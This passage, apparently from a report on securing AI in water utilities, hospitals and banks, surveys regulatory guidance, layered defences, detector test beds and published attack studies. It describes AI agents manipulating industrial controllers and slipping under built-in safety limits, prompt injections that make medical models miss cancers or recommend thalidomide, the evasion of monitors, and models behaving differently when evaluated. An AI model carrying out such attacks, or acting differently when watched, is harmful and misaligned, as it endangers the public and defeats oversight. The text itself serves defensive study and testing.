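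The agencies also tell operators what to demand from vendors. A vendor should explain which AI features a product contains, list its software components and say where its models run. It should warn customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should be able to switch AI features off, stop the vendor from training on plant data, and ask for a version that works without a constant internet connection. Vendors are obliged to meet these demands only if a contract includes them. A large power company can probably insist on that, but a small town's water utility may have to accept the product as offered.

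Before installing an AI system, the operator should test it first in simple simulations, then on realistic equipment that is not in service, and finally in the live plant. The operator should also decide in advance how poor the AI's output may become before the plant switches to its fallback.

### NIST's unfinished profile

NIST is working on more detailed guidance. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April 2026 a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile adapts NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to one field. This one should help operators choose risk-management practices and then state their requirements in a form that developers and suppliers can act on.

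Sheh and Stanley plan to cover old equipment, predictable behaviour, safe failure, testing and resistance to attack, and to reconcile the different meanings that AI and plant engineers give to the same terms. Their examples include monitoring systems hardened against manipulated input, optimisation software that degrades gracefully and alerts a supervisor when conditions turn bad, and compliance systems that can explain their outputs. CISA and its partners are less confident about such explanations and call it an open question whether current tools are good enough for industrial plants.

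The profile is not yet in a form that a utility could apply. On the page for its *Concept Note*, last updated on 7 April, NIST invites people to join a group that will advise on the profile. NIST's overview of its AI work, updated on 30 September, mentions no draft, and none appears to have come out by early December.

NIST is further along with its general guide to control-system security, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which it released as a draft in September, with comments open until 30 November. In January, ExecutiveGov reported that NIST was considering new guidance on AI and machine learning for this edition. The changes listed in NIST's announcement of the draft include new material on water systems, freight rail and network monitoring, but not AI.

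### An AI adviser for a utility's pumps

Suppose the water utility buys a second AI product, which forecasts demand and recommends pump speeds every 15 minutes to save electricity. Operators normally keep the pressure in the mains between 4 and 6 bar, and the oldest pipes may burst above 8 bar. A cautious design has four layers.

| Layer | Failure it stops | What can still go wrong | How to test it |
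|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data export | An intruder or manipulated model sends commands to the controllers through the AI link | False readings go out; someone steals the exported data | From the AI server, try to reach every controller |
| Advice to an operator | A recommendation that a competent person can see is wrong | A tired or trusting operator accepts it | Mix plausible bad advice into a simulator session |
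| Fixed limits in a separate safety system | Any command, from a person or a machine, that would push the pressure past a set limit | Harmful conditions inside the limits | Simulate high pressure at the safety sensor; try to change the limits over the network |
| Operation without the model | The model, its vendor or its internet connection fails | Staff have lost the skill or are too few | Switch the adviser off without warning |

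#### The export link

The utility can use a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. The adviser's recommendations then appear on a separate screen, and the operator enters any change by hand. This is slower and allows typing errors, but at one decision every 15 minutes the delay hardly matters. It conflicts with another suggestion by CISA and its partners, that displays for monitoring an AI system should ideally be part of the operators' existing screens. That would normally need a path back into the control network, so a separate screen seems worth the inconvenience here.

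Testers should also ask the vendor to carry out a routine repair and watch how its engineers connect. A diode on the main link does not protect the system if the vendor has a remote-maintenance connection that bypasses it.

#### The operator

The operator needs evidence independent of the AI adviser, such as a mechanical gauge reading or a call from a field crew. In a simulator, the utility can count how many dangerous recommendations each shift carries out, first on a quiet day and then during a burst main. Testing only on a quiet day would overstate the design's safety, since operators under pressure have less time to check recommendations.

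#### The safety system

The safety system should be a simple device that contains no AI, has its own pressure sensor and has no settings that anyone can change over the plant network. It should stop the pumps at a fixed pressure, regardless of who or what set their speed. In 2017 the Triton malware targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, so the safety system's separation from the rest of the plant also needs testing.

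It matters a great deal that the safety system has its own sensor. Suppose the AI adviser makes 12 dangerous recommendations a year, operators catch 90% of them, and the safety system stops 99% of the rest. If the layers fail independently, harm occurs 12 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.012 times a year, or about once in 83 years. But if one in ten of the dangerous recommendations comes from a faulty sensor that the operator and the safety system also rely on, neither stops those, and harm occurs about 1.2 times a year. The utility would therefore be far too confident if it multiplied success rates from separate tests without also testing what happens when the layers share a fault.

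#### Running without the model

Switching off the AI adviser should return the pumps to their conventional automatic schedule, but an attack that also disables the automation is harder to handle. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Most would therefore struggle to support a claim that staff can keep the water within legal limits by hand for three days. The survey records respondents' beliefs about their own organisations, and a drill might produce a lower figure.

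The adviser may also fail when the utility most needs it. Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A regional blackout that leaves the utility short of power for its pumps could also cut off an adviser hosted in a distant data centre. The utility should run drills in which both happen together.

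### Test beds for attack detectors

Much of the research on AI in control systems concerns detectors, which learn what normal readings look like and raise an alarm when readings deviate from that pattern. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), in Singapore, is a widely used water test bed. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes its six stages, which include chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. SWaT's best-known dataset, recorded about a decade ago, contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as valves and pumps that carry out commands). It covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers tampered with sensor and actuator values.

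*SRLR* (2025) uses this dataset and also tests detectors on load frequency control, which keeps a power grid's frequency steady by adjusting how much electricity generators produce. One neural network caught 99% of the grid attacks, and 99% of its alarms were correct. Another detector, OmniAnomaly, caught 93%, but only 60% of its alarms were correct. Under a second scoring method, OmniAnomaly's figures rose to 100% and 97%, so a buyer needs to know which scoring method a vendor used. As a defence, *SRLR* proposes recovering a controller's rules as a formula from its recorded behaviour, so that engineers can see which rule an attack has broken.

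Even a well-scored detector may be a nuisance in a real plant. About 12% of the readings in the SWaT test data come from attacks. Take a detector that flags 90% of attacked readings and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. On the test data, about 93% of its alarms would be correct. In a plant that is under attack for one day a year, only about 20% would be:

0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 364) ≈ 0.20

Operators may start to ignore alarms if four in five are false. For this reason, CISA and its partners ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. A utility can make this comparison before buying a detector by running it silently on a few months of the utility's own data.

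An attacker may also fool the detector. In 2020 Erba and colleagues attacked detectors using data from WADI, a related test bed for water distribution. By altering the readings of 4 of WADI's 82 sensors, they reduced the share of attack readings that one detector caught from 68% to 12%. Those detectors are now outdated, but the result is still a good reason to test newer ones with an adaptive attack, since someone who can change a pump's speed may also be able to change the readings that would reveal it.

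### Test beds where AI is the attacker

In other recent experiments, the AI acts as the attacker. These experiments also matter for AI advisers, because a model that follows a hidden instruction could become an attacker inside any network it can reach.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025 to reproduce cyberattacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. When a tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to a different method that worked. The speed helps defenders, who can repeat an attack after each repair to test the repair, but it also helps attackers.

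In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI agent can turn network access into physical harm. They connected four commercial controllers from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to simulated tanks and heaters. Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered. It had up to 100 actions and one hour, and it succeeded if it kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

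The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31%). GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the other four models in 5 to 15 each. Newer models have come out since, so the overall rate probably understates what an attacker could do now.

In 98 runs, the agent never read data from the controller, mostly because of two unfamiliar communication protocols. Unfamiliar protocols are poor protection. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same processes on a software controller with one common protocol, the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the real controllers.

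The most useful finding for plant designers concerns what happened after an agent had changed a relevant value. Each controller program had built-in protection, and the agents often got around it by staying where it did not apply:

| Simulated process | Harmful state | Built-in protection | Successes after a relevant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Recovery starts at 90% | 25 of 34 |
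| Heater | Temperature above 130°C | Cut-out above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | Recovery lowers the level but leaves the heater as it was | 19 of 34 |
| Four linked tanks | One tank above 85%, another between 45% and 60% | Lockout only when an upper tank passes 95% | 11 of 33 |

In the pump example, a safety system that trips at 8 bar would let an attacker hold the pressure at 7.9 bar for weeks, which old pipes might not survive. The utility could add a lower pressure limit that trips the system if the pressure stays above it for too long. It should also look for harmful combinations, such as two pumps that are each within their limits but together overload one main. Tests that check only whether the pumps stop at 8 bar would miss both problems.

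In a matched set of 90 runs, the agents' success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64% when Zhou and colleagues gave them more detailed readings from the process. The researchers therefore recommend keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change settings. A one-way export keeps the two separate for the adviser, but a thief who steals the exported data and finds another way into the plant could combine the data with that access.

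Zhou and colleagues did not test the defences they recommend. Their controllers were designed to accept changes, and the set-up had no human operators or independent safety system. Repeating the runs with a separate safety controller would show how much of the 31% remains, and adding an operator would show whether people notice in time.

Booz Allen, a US consultancy, tested a longer route in its own isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. From a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. A utility that reviews its security logs once a day would learn of such an attack long after it had finished. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from alarming results, and a laboratory network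 may be easier to cross than a real one. However, *PLCBench* also supports the finding that AI agents can now do this kind of work without being given details of the target.

These experiments tested detectors and attackers, but not an AI system that advises a human operator. Utilities therefore have little direct evidence about whether poisoned documents or false readings could cause such a system to mislead trained staff.

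### From guidance and test beds to working plants

The agencies' guidance is voluntary. It is good evidence of what specialists consider sensible, since nine agencies agreed on it and companies with practical experience, such as BP, contributed. It is much weaker evidence that the measures work, because the agencies don't compare plants that follow the advice with plants that don't. Five of the other named contributors (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) sell security products.

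Many utilities have not taken much simpler precautions. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. A one-way link to an AI adviser won't protect a utility if attackers can reach its controllers by another route. An industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, has asked CISA for binding rules, but only for equipment owned by federal agencies, so the rules would not bind a town's water utility.

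Pendleton and colleagues want operators and governments to act before AI becomes so embedded that it is expensive to change. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and argue that utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since.

Test beds are much simpler than the plants they represent. SWaT can treat 5 gallons of water a minute, or about 27,000 litres a day, enough for the household use of fewer than a hundred Americans. *PLCBench* used one controller at a time. A city's system may have hundreds of controllers of different ages, undocumented repairs, and staff who know which gauges are unreliable. Some of these differences would slow an attacker down and others would provide more ways in, so success rates from a test bed could be too high or too low for a real plant.

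Utilities could test under more realistic conditions without risking the water supply. When a pumping station is out of service for maintenance, testers could attack its own controllers with the real safety system switched on, the pumps isolated from the water mains and the regular operators on shift.

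## AI in hospitals and banks: experiments, approval rules and supervised tests

Hospitals have more direct evidence than utilities about what happens when someone manipulates an AI adviser. Since 2025 researchers have repeatedly attacked medical models, and others have measured how doctors respond to wrong advice. Banks have published few comparable experiments, but the European Union requires its most important banks to let hired attackers test their live systems.

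### Attacks on models that read scans, questions and video

All the main experiments used prompt injection, which, unlike poisoned training data, leaves the model unchanged. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) took 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides, and added an instruction to report a healthy organ, sometimes in writing that a person would probably overlook. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) inserted text promoting an unsafe treatment into 12 scripted conversations between a patient and a chatbot. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false captions on 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy.

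| Study | Models | Measure | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues | Four, including GPT-4o | Cancers missed | 17–41% | 57–92% |
| Lee and colleagues | Three small commercial models | Unsafe recommendations | 4 of 108 | 102 of 108 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct answers, with the caption on screen throughout | 65–80% | 16–50% |

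Larger models did not do much better. Lee and colleagues tried to get GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the three, since a model that recommends the drug 55% of the time would still do so in all five attempts about once in 20. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

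How much these results matter depends on what access the attacker needs. In the thalidomide test, malicious code in the patient's browser altered the question on its way to the model. An attacker with that much control could also rewrite the answer on the screen, so the test is better evidence about the model than about the added danger to patients. A manipulated scan is more worrying because hospitals routinely receive images from outside clinics. In the surgical case, Zhang and colleagues expect an attacker to alter the video between the camera and the model, so the surgeon's own screen might look normal. A caption at the start of the clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 71%, and one that stayed up throughout lowered it to 50%.

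A model can also follow an attacker's instructions without hurting anyone, for example by adding a pointless sentence to a discharge letter. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, therefore scores clinical harm as well as attack success. It checks the scoring against two clinicians' judgments of 300 responses. Hospitals would learn more from the harm score than from an attack success rate alone.

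### What filters and monitors caught

Clusmann and colleagues asked a second copy of each model to supervise the first and look for malicious content. They also told the models to behave ethically. Neither measure worked for three of the four models, even in combination. For the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions cut successful attacks from 65% to 28%. Some of the failures probably occurred because the supervisor read the same image and was exposed to the same hidden instruction.

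In a newer approach, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (*What the model knows but does not say*, 2026) used a second AI system to translate the internal activity of Google's open-weight Gemma-3-27B into plain words. An automated judge then read either that description or the model's answer, without seeing the patient's documents. When a hidden instruction made the model leave a disease out of its summary, the judge caught the omission in 2 of 50 cases when reading the answers and in 49 of 50 when reading the descriptions.

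The monitor did badly against the best-hidden attack in the study. This attack made Gemma recommend a particular blood-pressure drug in all 50 text cases, and the judge caught seven of them from the descriptions and none from the answers. On a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged 6 of 50 attacked cases and 6 of 50 clean ones, so the monitor did not distinguish between them. A hospital needs access to the model's internal activity to use this method. It has that access if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but with a closed model it would depend on the provider to run the monitor.

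### Whether doctors notice

Two physicians read 234 of Gemma's answers and flagged almost none of the summaries that omitted a disease. They saw only the answers, so a doctor who also had the original letter might have noticed more, but a summary is meant to save the doctor from reading the letter. The physicians flagged far more of the drug recommendations based on manipulated images, 87% and 74% under the two versions of the attack. In one version, the answers usually revealed the manipulation by citing an "institutional prescribing note".

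An intruder can also replace the X-rays that doctors and AI models rely on. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes before being warned about them. After the warning, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy, when guessing would have given 50%. Four AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the same kind of image, so a hospital could not count on radiologists or models to catch the fakes that the other missed. The researchers suggest that X-ray machines digitally sign each image when they take it, which would expose a later substitution.

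Doctors may also accept an AI's mistake on a genuine image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The product was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms. A real product should be wrong less often, but doctors might then trust it more.

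Other results are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists judged that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, which the people supervising the system usually caught. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted wrong outputs from an AI agent in 23.9% of cases. However, both studies concern accidental errors, and an attacker can choose an error that looks ordinary.

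Doctors can also influence an AI model's diagnoses. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how clinicians' notes affected 21 models. Every model listed the right diagnosis among its top three less often when given misleading notes, and more often when given expert notes. A hospital therefore can't count the doctor and the model as independent safeguards.

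None of these experiments tested an attacked model with doctors who had the full patient record and a normal workload. A teaching hospital could do this with simulated patients, secretly altering a few summaries and counting how many wrong treatments the doctors order.

### What device regulators require

A company that sells AI for diagnosis or treatment usually has to satisfy a medical-device regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under Section 524B of the main US law on medical devices, makers of products with software that can connect to the internet must supply a list of software components and a plan for finding and repairing vulnerabilities after sale. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, stresses that these requirements are legally binding. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a security vendor, the FDA judges the repair plan before it clears the product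 and can put an application on hold if required information is missing.

The threat model, a description of who might attack the product and how, comes from FDA guidance, currently *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the changes in this version as minor and says they align it with new quality rules. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) advises makers to also consider the routers, phones and other devices in a hospital or home through which an intruder could reach the product.

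The FDA recommends measures such as training the model on attack examples, verifying its inputs and checking that nobody has altered the training data, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. Lee and colleagues' complaint that US and European rules lack requirements for resistance to attack is therefore too sweeping, at least for the FDA's advice. But they are right that a recommendation does not oblige a maker to hire people to attack the model. A component list doesn't help much either, because the name of the base model doesn't show how easily a hidden instruction can steer it.

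Approval rules designed for finished products are awkward to apply to software that changes. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks they could bring. For example, the maker of an X-ray reader might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners if it still finds at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The maker can then release the update without a new application, but needs a new review to add another disease.

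The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to manage information security in line with the state of the art and to specify the IT protections a hospital needs. Official guidance from 2019 explains how to do this, including how to analyze threats. For most diagnostic AI, a private certifier called a notified body checks the evidence before sale and must approve significant changes. The EU's AI Act will also require makers to protect against poisoned data and manipulated inputs, starting in August 2027 at the earliest for medical devices. It exempts changes from a new assessment if the maker defined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

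### Where a general-purpose chatbot falls outside

Both systems depend on what purpose the maker sells the product for. A chatbot sold for writing and general questions is normally not a medical device, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it. In that case, its developer does not have to give the device regulator a threat model, component list or change plan. The same underlying model can be covered by the rules when another company sells it as a tool for diagnosing skin cancer.

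US law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, as long as it does not analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the reasons for its advice. A tool that suggests treatments from a patient's notes may qualify, but one that analyses CT scans does not. The exemption relies on doctors checking the advice, and the experiments on doctors give reason to doubt that they always will. No regulator will have required attack tests for an exempt tool, so a hospital that buys one has to commission its own.

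### Utah's staged release

A product can also enter medicine through an agreement with a state. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

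The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. Nolla must keep its test systems separate from its live ones and check that nobody has tampered with its software. It must not use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical harm. All parties must sign any change to the safety protocol.

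Staged release is sensible, but small samples can miss rare serious errors. If reviewers found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne cream but not for a blood thinner.

Weekly samples are worse at finding a targeted attack. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a doctor reads 50 at random, and an attacker manipulates five. The sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and the doctor must still recognise that it was manipulated. Reviewers also see only what is in the record. If a patient hides a pregnancy, a prescription for an acne cream that pregnant patients should not use will look correct.

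The stages are based on the number of patients, regardless of changes to the software. If Nolla or a supplier changed the model after the 500th patient, the early reviews would apply to a system no longer in use. The state could restart the first stage, perhaps shortened, after each important change. It could also have testers pose as patients and try to manipulate the system, so that the reviewers know which prescriptions to check.

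#### The earlier refill pilot

Utah had already let an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes how physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then randomly check about 10% of later ones. Counting by class is a good idea because otherwise hundreds of safe blood-pressure renewals could hide a problem with a rarely prescribed drug. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic relies on patients' photographs of their old labels. If a label is forged, the photograph may also fool a doctor who reviews it later.

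Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported that outside testers could change the advice of the company's chatbot within a session by feeding it false medical rules. Nobody received a wrong prescription because of the test. But a review of ordinary patients would probably never reveal this kind of weakness, since ordinary patients don't attack the system.

Experts disagree about Utah's prescription renewal pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) set out its concerns in an April letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, and the state replied the next day. The physician Eric Bressman calls the state's approach a flawed playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, thinks the pilot has meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine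 with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

### Hired attackers inside working banks

Financial supervisors worry more about whether a bank can keep operating under attack than about individual products. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) therefore requires designated institutions, generally those whose failure would affect many others, to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) describes as the first harmonised standards of this kind for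 the whole EU financial sector.

A test begins with a specialist intelligence provider researching which criminal groups and hostile states would plausibly attack the bank being tested. The provider then proposes scenarios based on their methods. A small control team inside the bank selects at least three, and the supervisor has to approve the plan.

The attackers then work against the live systems that hold customers' money, without most of the bank's security staff knowing about the test. *DORA Article 26*, an unofficial guide from DORA TLPT, gives a minimum of 12 weeks for this phase. The control team can stop the attack if it threatens real services. The attackers report within four weeks, then review the attack with the defenders to find out which steps the bank missed.

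The supervisor follows the test as it happens and receives a summary of the findings, a repair plan and proof that the bank followed the rules. It then issues an attestation that the test was carried out properly, which a bank can receive even if the attackers succeeded in every scenario. Customers and rival banks normally see none of the findings, for the same reason that a developer withholds the details of a failed security test.

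### How far such a test covers AI

The DORA test covers the systems behind a bank's critical or important functions, including those that outside suppliers run. DORA has no separate requirement to test AI. A model that screens payments for fraud could easily fall within the test, while a chatbot that explains mortgage terms might not.

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to read invoices from business customers and prepare payments for a clerk to approve. The attackers could send an invoice that manipulates the assistant and see whether money leaves the bank. This would test the model, its permissions, the payment limits and the clerk together, which none of the hospital experiments did. One successful payment would be strong evidence of a problem, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence of safety, because the same manipulation can fail with one wording and work with another.

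The attackers may also never touch the assistant, because stealing an employee's password may be a quicker way to reach their target. A bank that wants to test its AI should ask for a scenario in which the attackers have to go through the assistant. The rules make this easier by allowing one of the scenarios to use a threat that nobody has yet carried out.

Two other supervisors approach AI through existing duties. The New York State Department of Financial Services explained in an October 2024 letter how its cybersecurity rules apply to AI. The letter adds no new requirements, but the department expects companies to include AI in their risk assessments, check their suppliers and limit access to the data that AI systems use. The Bank of England's supervisory arm has applied principles for managing model risk since May 2024. It expects larger banks to keep an inventory of their models, have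 independent staff validate them and apply the same standards to models bought from outside. Neither document requires anyone to test an AI system by attacking it while it is in use.

### Many banks and few model providers

A bank can test its own assistant well and still depend on a model that many competitors use. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all providers named, up from 18% in 2022.

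In a hypothetical group of ten banks, each has a 1% chance in a given month that a faulty update disables its assistant. The chance that all ten fail together is negligible if they use ten independent providers, but 1% if they share one. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the banks can do far more damage if they all stop checking payments on the same afternoon than if they do so in different years. Each bank's own risk assessment would show the same 1% either way, so only a supervisor that looks across the sector would notice the difference.

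Keeping a second provider in reserve protects a bank against an outage if the bank has tested switching to it. It protects less well against prompt injection. In the medical studies, the same kinds of attack worked to some degree on all the models tested, which came from several companies.

DORA lets EU authorities directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, through which many banks buy AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can therefore examine the companies that host many of the models, but have no such power over undesignated developers that sell directly to banks. DORA also allows several banks to test a shared supplier together, which would suit a model provider and cost each bank less.

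### A model that changes every month

Health regulators approve a product before it reaches patients, while financial supervisors monitor an organisation for as long as it operates. Neither approach works well for a model that its provider updates monthly.

In health, approval covers the version that the maker submitted. A change plan helps if the maker controls the updates, but the maker of a diagnostic tool may be renting the model from a provider. The provider can then change how the model responds to hidden instructions without altering any feature in the plan. The maker can ask for a fixed version and test each replacement before switching, but providers eventually withdraw old versions, so this only delays the change. A maker that tests only accuracy could also approve an update that makes the tool better at reading scans but more likely to follow attackers' instructions.

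In finance, a provider that updates its model monthly will release about 36 versions in a three-year testing cycle, and twelve weeks of test attacks would cover about three of them. The supervisor could still learn whether the bank tracks updates, limits what the model may do and can work without it. These safeguards remain useful whichever version is running. But the supervisor would not know whether the current version is easier to manipulate than those tested.

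Hospitals and banks could both rerun a fixed set of attacks, plus some new ones, before accepting each update. Five attempts would be too few, because if an update raised the share of successful attacks from 5% to 15%, there would be a 44% chance that all five failed. With 200 attempts, the tester would expect about 30 successes instead of 10, a large enough difference to justify keeping the old version while someone finds the cause.

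## Incident reports, monitoring and recovery

Old security test results can become unreliable because the provider changes the model, the data drifts, staff connect new tools, or attackers learn new methods. A hospital or bank that repeats its attack tests before accepting each update addresses only the first of these. Once a system is in use, most new evidence about its security comes from monitoring and incident reports.

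### Why a passed test stops counting

Suppose the water utility tests its control-room assistant in January, and none of 200 manipulated documents gets it to give false advice. In March the provider replaces the underlying model. In June the utility starts drawing water from a second river, and chlorine readings that used to signal a fault become normal. In September an engineer lets the assistant open maintenance orders, so a manipulated document could now send a crew to the wrong pump. Meanwhile, attackers have kept trying new wordings. By December the January result is very weak evidence that the assistant can still resist manipulated documents.

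The January result may also have been too favourable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST's March report, points out that controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use and that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

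Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in spring 2025 with more than 250 participants. They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. An attack may first show up outside the security category. For example, a hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant stall would look like an ordinary service fault.

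Participants complained that they had no agreed standards for what to measure or how to respond when a measurement looks wrong. Their comments are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common each one is.

### What to log and when to test again

Rao and colleagues list when to re-evaluate a system as an open question. A workable rule would be to re-evaluate it on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter, and whenever one of the events in this table occurs.

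| What changes | What to record | What should trigger a retest |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Exact version, settings and standing instructions | Any new version |
| The data | Typical inputs, and how often answers later prove wrong | Either figure crosses a limit set in advance |
| The connections | Every tool, permission and action | Any new tool or wider permission |
| The attackers | Blocked or suspicious inputs; incidents elsewhere | A new attack that could work on this system |

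A small change in wording may need only a short set of tests, but permission to act on equipment calls for the full set.

For each answer, the utility should also keep the documents the assistant retrieved and a note of what the operator did next. Without the documents, an investigator could see that the assistant called a low chlorine reading normal, but not that it was following an instruction in a contractor's report. Different companies often hold these records. The provider knows which version answered, the vendor has the instructions and documents, and the utility knows what its operator did. Rao and colleagues count such fragmented logging among the main barriers to monitoring. A shared reference number for each request would let an investigator match the records, if the contracts require each company to keep its records.

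How long to keep logs depends partly on how patient the attacker is. Google could still find Linwei Ding's first uploads about 19 months later, which would have been impossible if it had deleted its logs after 90 days. Keeping logs longer also carries a risk, because they may contain patients' questions or network diagrams that attackers want. When staff use AI through personal accounts, the employer has no logs of that use.

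Drift is hard to see in small samples. If 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong and drift doubles this to 2%, a supervisor who checks 50 answers a week would find on average one error a week instead of one every two weeks, which could easily be chance. After 20 weeks the supervisor would expect 20 errors instead of 10, which is a fairly clear difference. By then, operators would have relied on the worse system for almost five months. Checking also requires somebody to know the right answer. The utility can compare a demand forecast with actual demand the next day, but a hospital may never find out whether a chatbot's advice was correct.

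### Pinning, rollback and manual operation

Version pinning means telling the provider to keep serving one fixed version of the model until the customer agrees to change. A careful update then has four steps:

1. Run the new version silently on real requests and compare its answers with those of the pinned one.
2. Repeat the attack tests on the new version.
3. Move a small group of users to it.
4. Keep the old version ready, and return to it if errors or successful attacks pass a limit set beforehand.

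The last step, rollback, returns the system to an earlier version. It works only if the utility has saved the whole set-up, including instructions, filters, permissions and the document folder. If a poisoned manual caused the trouble, the old model will read the same manual and may make the same mistake. Rollback also can't retrieve a leaked network diagram or call back a maintenance crew that has already left. The old version may contain a weakness that the update was meant to repair, so a system pinned to an older version needs someone to follow the provider's security notices.

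A utility that runs downloaded weights can keep a version for as long as it likes, whereas the provider of a hosted model eventually withdraws each version. If no available version is safe, the utility has to switch to manual operation or conventional automation. It should decide in advance who may order the switch, because an operator who has to find a manager at 3 a.m. will probably leave the assistant running.

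### The test environments of summer 2026

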